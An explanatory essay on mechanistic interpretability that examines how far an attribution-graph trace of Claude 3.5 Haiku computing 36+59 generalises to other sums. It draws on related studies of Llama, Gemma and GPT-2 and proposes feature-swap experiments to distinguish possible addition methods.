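A model can use the same method on two prompts but rely on different parts. Both 36+59 and 38+57 equal 95, but if the model looks up pairs of last digits, it needs an entry for 6+9 for the first sum and 8+7 for the second. One MLP layer can also contribute to both addition and a multiple-choice question, but that doesn't mean the model answers both by the same method.

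The circuit found can depend on how importance is estimated, even when the model and prompts stay the same. Li and Subramani compared their two ways of estimating importance on the same tasks. For circuits of heads and layers, the average Jaccard index between the two results was 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks were more alike, at 0.56, when both were found with the same estimate. A comparison between two sums would therefore have to use the same procedure for both and repeat it on fresh prompts to measure how much the circuit varies regardless of the sum.

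A circuit can fail to transfer even when the model uses the same method on both sets of prompts. In column addition, for example, 36+59 requires a carry and 36+52 does not. In one of Kruthoff's small transformers, switching off about 86 neurons abolished carrying but left sums without a carry intact. A circuit found only on sums without a carry could omit those neurons and fail on 36+59, while a circuit found on sums with a carry would probably work on both. Transfer would then go only one way, as it most often did in the tests by Rai and colleagues, even though the model used column addition for every sum.

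## How far one traced sum speaks for other sums

The trace of 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku describes one calculation in detail. It could support claims of very different scope:

1. Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough size with an exact last digit.
2. It does the same for other sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.
3. It adds any two numbers below 100 this way when the prompt is a bare sum.
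4. It also does so in conversations, tables and other formats.
5. Other language models add this way too.

### How many sums resemble 36+59

Two numbers from 0 to 99 can form 10,000 sums, counting 36+59 and 59+36 separately. There are 100 ordered pairs of last digits, 45 of which produce a carry, and each pair occurs in 100 sums. The pairs 6+9 and 9+6 together cover 200 sums, or 2 per cent.

The trace shows one entry in Claude's lookup table for last digits. If Claude has a lookup feature for every pair of last digits and ignores their order, the table has 55 entries, 25 of which produce a carry.

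Sums also differ in whether the total reaches 100:

| | Total below 100 | Total of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Last digits produce a carry | 2,025 | 2,475 |
| Last digits produce no carry | 3,025 | 2,475 |

So 36+59 belongs to the smallest of the four groups, and almost half of the sums have a three-digit total. Parts of the trace apply to more sums than the whole trace does. "Sum ends in 5" is true of 1,000 sums, and "sum ends in 95" is true of 100, of which 96 equal 95 and four equal 195.

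### The limits that the researchers state

Lindsey and colleagues offer their examples as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular case. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it. They also call the published cases a biased sample, shaped by the limitations of their tools, which gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts. Any sums that depend on a mechanism the tools represent poorly would be less likely to be published. The one-quarter figure covers prompts of all kinds, so the rate for sums may well be higher.

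The hand-made groups of features are another limit. The researchers chose the groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they did not adjust them to fit the results. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that manual grouping makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises, because another prompt may activate different members of the same group. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the replacement model grew larger.

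A graph of 36+52 with unfamiliar features would therefore not prove that Claude adds those numbers differently. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard the generalisation they can detect as a lower bound. They compared graphs for prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Interventions gave clearer evidence of generalisation. When the researchers replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a suitable synonym in each language.

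For one other behaviour, rhyming, they also measured how often an intervention works. Claude seems to choose a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends in it, and they found features for these planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. When they inserted features for two other words in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. For addition, they describe individual examples and give no such rate.

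### This sum and others with the same last digits

The first claim has the best support, because the interventions on 36+59 affected the last-digit path and the size path largely separately. It is less clear what Claude would answer if only the size path failed. It is also unknown how much of the answer the published diagram explains, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure this for their simplified diagrams.

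There is indirect but quite good evidence that the model computes other sums with the same last digits, such as 26+39, in the same way as the traced sum. The 6+9 lookup is active for sums with different tens digits, and its connections lead to features for at least six of the ten possible endings from 05 to 95.

Intervening on one of the other sums would be a direct test. Suppressing the 6+9 lookup in 26+39 should spread Claude's predictions over a few numbers around 65, as it did around 95 in the original sum.

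### What the data on all 10,000 sums add

The evidence for the third claim is broader than one trace out of 10,000 sums. The operand plots by Ameisen and colleagues cover all of these sums, and the connections they calculated between features form a more general version of the graph for 36+59. Claude also answers all the sums correctly, so its method doesn't visibly fail on any group of them.

These data include sums without a carry, such as those that use the lookup for 4+1. This doesn't distinguish Claude's method from column addition, which also finds the last digit the same way with or without a carry. The two methods differ in how they get the tens digit.

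The features for size are more informative. The operand plot for the "sum is about 92" feature shows a broad diagonal band that includes both 41+51 and 36+56. Both sums equal 92, but only the second has a carry. Claude could therefore use the same feature for sums with and without a carry.

An operand plot shows when a feature is active, but neither the plot nor the connections show whether Claude needs that feature. Claude might remember the answer to 50+50 or 2+3 even while the usual addition features are active. There are 100 sums of a number with itself and 1,900 with at least one single-digit operand, so such exceptions could be fairly common. Only interventions can show what Claude uses, and the ones reported for addition cover 36+59 and a citation with the same two numbers.

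Addition is a relatively easy behaviour to study because researchers can list every sum of two numbers below 100 and check every answer. They can't list every harmful request that a model should refuse, and people may disagree about the right response to some of them. Even with sums, Ameisen and colleagues had trouble using text examples alone to tell apart size features of different precision. They expect this to be much harder for refusal, where dozens of features may differ only by degree.

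### Addition in other formats

The evidence that Claude adds the same way in other formats comes from a few examples, such as the conversation, the tables and the journal citation. It would help to know how often the mechanism is absent, and whether Claude uses it in such texts for other numbers.

The numbers in the journal citation are easy to vary. Calculating the year for volume 36 of *Polymer* (1959+36) involves a carry, but calculating the year for volume 30 (1959+30, or 1989) does not. Tracing both citations would test a different pair of last digits and the effect of a carry in the same kind of text.

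In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons, that the model uses both for sums and for questions about months and other repeating cycles. This is strong evidence that Llama has one addition mechanism for several formats, but it doesn't show that Claude's mechanism is equally general.

### Tracing addition in open models

Outsiders cannot trace Claude because Anthropic does not publish its weights. The 18-layer research model in which Ameisen and colleagues found similar features is also Anthropic's. But in May 2025, the company released software for building attribution graphs of open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) gives worked examples on multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, with none on addition. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists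 ready-made replacement features for the same two models. Llama is the better match for Claude here because, unlike Gemma, it encodes 36 as a single token.

Other researchers have since traced addition in open models. The most thorough comparison is by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, who examined Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 10,000 sums. They traced the model's own neurons instead of learned features, so their results do not depend on a trained replacement. For each sum, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer. They then calculated

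score = P(contribution to a sum in the class > contribution to a sum outside it),

where a class could be all sums that end in 5. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that the contribution separates the two groups perfectly.

For every last digit, Arora and colleagues found at least one neuron with a score above 0.93, and the best neuron for sums ending in 5 scored 0.995. Neurons for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 scored close to chance, as expected if the model works with decimal digits. The tens-digit neurons made noisier contributions, and they suggest that these neurons may track the approximate sum instead. The scores fit this idea, because one neuron in layer 20 scored above 0.92 for both a tens digit of 3 and a tens digit of 4. A neuron that computed the exact digit should separate the two.

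This work extends the two-part description to a second model and to sums with and without a carry. But the neurons' contributions were estimated from gradients, not measured by switching neurons off. The neuron types compared with Claude's features also describe only the sum and do not include lookups such as 6+9, so the comparison does not show whether Llama reaches the last digit by the same step.

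*ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling that Anthropic's researchers did by hand. Its labels for addition include "ones digit 5 bias" and "sums near 42", which resemble Claude's last-digit and size features. On a prompt that the model answers with 42, switching off the group labelled "correct large addition" lowered the probability of that answer to 70.3 per cent. Switching off many of the other groups left it above 90 per cent, so a group can have a plausible label without being necessary for the answer.

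Some features in these models correspond to single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for the 28 addition neurons from Llama in three publicly available sets of features. Most of the features that write to the part of the running vector used for addition closely matched these neurons, and only the matching features strongly affected the answers. Removing their contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. So at least in Llama, features important for addition reflect something in the model itself, not just how researchers trained the replacement.

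Features chosen from one prompt can turn out to matter for few similar prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* traces GPT-2 Small on "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the model should predict a later year. The researchers selected features from this prompt and tested them on about 100 starting years. One feature contributed only when the year was 1711, and another only from 1706 to 1714. Other features favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. Goodfire suspects that other prompts would reveal many more narrow features, and suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The 6+9 lookup is similarly narrow, although its operand plot shows which sums it covers.

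The trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku also cannot show whether later Claude models add the same way. Their developers would have to trace them separately, preferably on the same sums.

### A better sample of sums

A random sample would give an idea of how common the mechanism is. Suppose that researchers trace n randomly chosen sums and find the mechanism in all of them. With 95 per cent confidence, the share of sums that use it is then at least p, where

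pⁿ = 0.05.

The value of p is only 5 per cent for one sum, but rises to 90 per cent for 29. If only a quarter of the graphs were clear enough to interpret, researchers would need to trace about 116 sums to get 29 clear graphs. They would also have to report the unclear graphs, because those might be the ones with a different mechanism.

Random sums are not ideal for finding out what makes a difference, so the sample should also include deliberate comparisons:

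| Comparison | Sums | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| With and without a carry | 36+59 = 95, 36+52 = 88 | Whether a carry brings in other features |
| Either side of the carry | 36+53 = 89, 36+54 = 90 | The same, with the smallest possible change |
| Same total | 36+59 = 95, 41+54 = 95 | The same, with an identical answer |
| Same last digits | 16+9 = 25, 26+39 = 65, 36+59 = 95 | Whether Claude reuses the 6+9 lookup |
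| Across 100 | 46+59 = 105, 86+52 = 138 | Whether three-digit totals need other steps |
| Swapped operands | 36+59 = 95, 59+36 = 95 | Whether the order matters |

The first comparison keeps the first operand and both tens digits the same, but the last digit and the total change along with the carry. Researchers therefore also need to compare 36+59 with 41+54, where the carry changes but the answer stays the same. They could repeat this second comparison many times, because 36 of the 96 sums that equal 95 have a carry and 60 do not.

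Before tracing 36+52, researchers could use the operand plots to predict which features should be active and what role each should play. A graph that matched these predictions would be better evidence for a shared mechanism than one they interpreted only after tracing it.

Researchers would also need to know how much two graphs of the same sum can differ. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of feature sets for one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. Of the about 262,000 features in a set, between 21,000 and 67,000 had a close match in the other, depending on the training method. If a feature from the graph of 36+59 is missing from the graph of another sum, researchers should therefore check whether it also disappears when they trace 36+59 again with a newly trained replacement model.

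Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, show how to test a mechanism on many prompts. They started from an example in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They recorded how features responded to several related prompts and grouped the features by fixed rules. They swapped these groups between states in Gemma-2-2B to see whether the model would name the other state's capital. It did for 72.8 per cent of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7 per cent for random features. Both figures are somewhat generous because they count the best result for each pair from several combinations and strengths.

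The success rate was 77.8 per cent for prompts about who wrote a book, 41.7 per cent for prompts about who founded a company and 18.9 per cent for prompts about a painter's first name. So a mechanism can work for most prompts of one kind and still be much harder to confirm in a similar task.

For addition, the equivalent would be to swap lookup features between sums. With well-chosen sums, this would also show how Claude gets the tens digit. Take 36+52 = 88 and replace the lookup for 6+2 with another one, leaving the size features as they are. Three possible methods lead to different answers:

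| Method | With the 6+5 lookup | With the 6+9 lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size and last digit | 91 | 85 |
| Column addition with a separate carry | 81 | 85 |
| Column addition, where the lookup also supplies the carry | 91 | 95 |

The first lookup changes the last digit to 1. The number ending in 1 that is nearest to 88 is 91. Column addition with the original carry of 0 would instead keep the 8 in the tens place and give 81. The second lookup changes the last digit to 5. The nearest number is then 85, but a lookup that brings its own carry would give 95. The nearest-number predictions hold only if Claude's estimate is between 86 and 90, so researchers should repeat the test with several sums.

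They should also run the test on sums that have a carry. In 46+45 = 91, for example, they could replace the lookup for 6+5 with the one for 6+3, and then with the one for 1+2. If the model combines a rough size with a last digit, the two answers would be 89 and 93. If it computes the carry separately, they would be 99 and 93. If the lookup also supplies the carry, they would be 89 and 83.

If both kinds of sum matched the first row, that would be strong evidence for one shared mechanism, even if their graphs had few features in common. The strongest evidence against it would be a group of features that is active on every sum with a carry and on no others, and whose removal makes the answer 10 too low. If the swaps worked only for totals below 100, the result would be mixed, and the claim would hold for at most 5,050 of the 10,000 sums.
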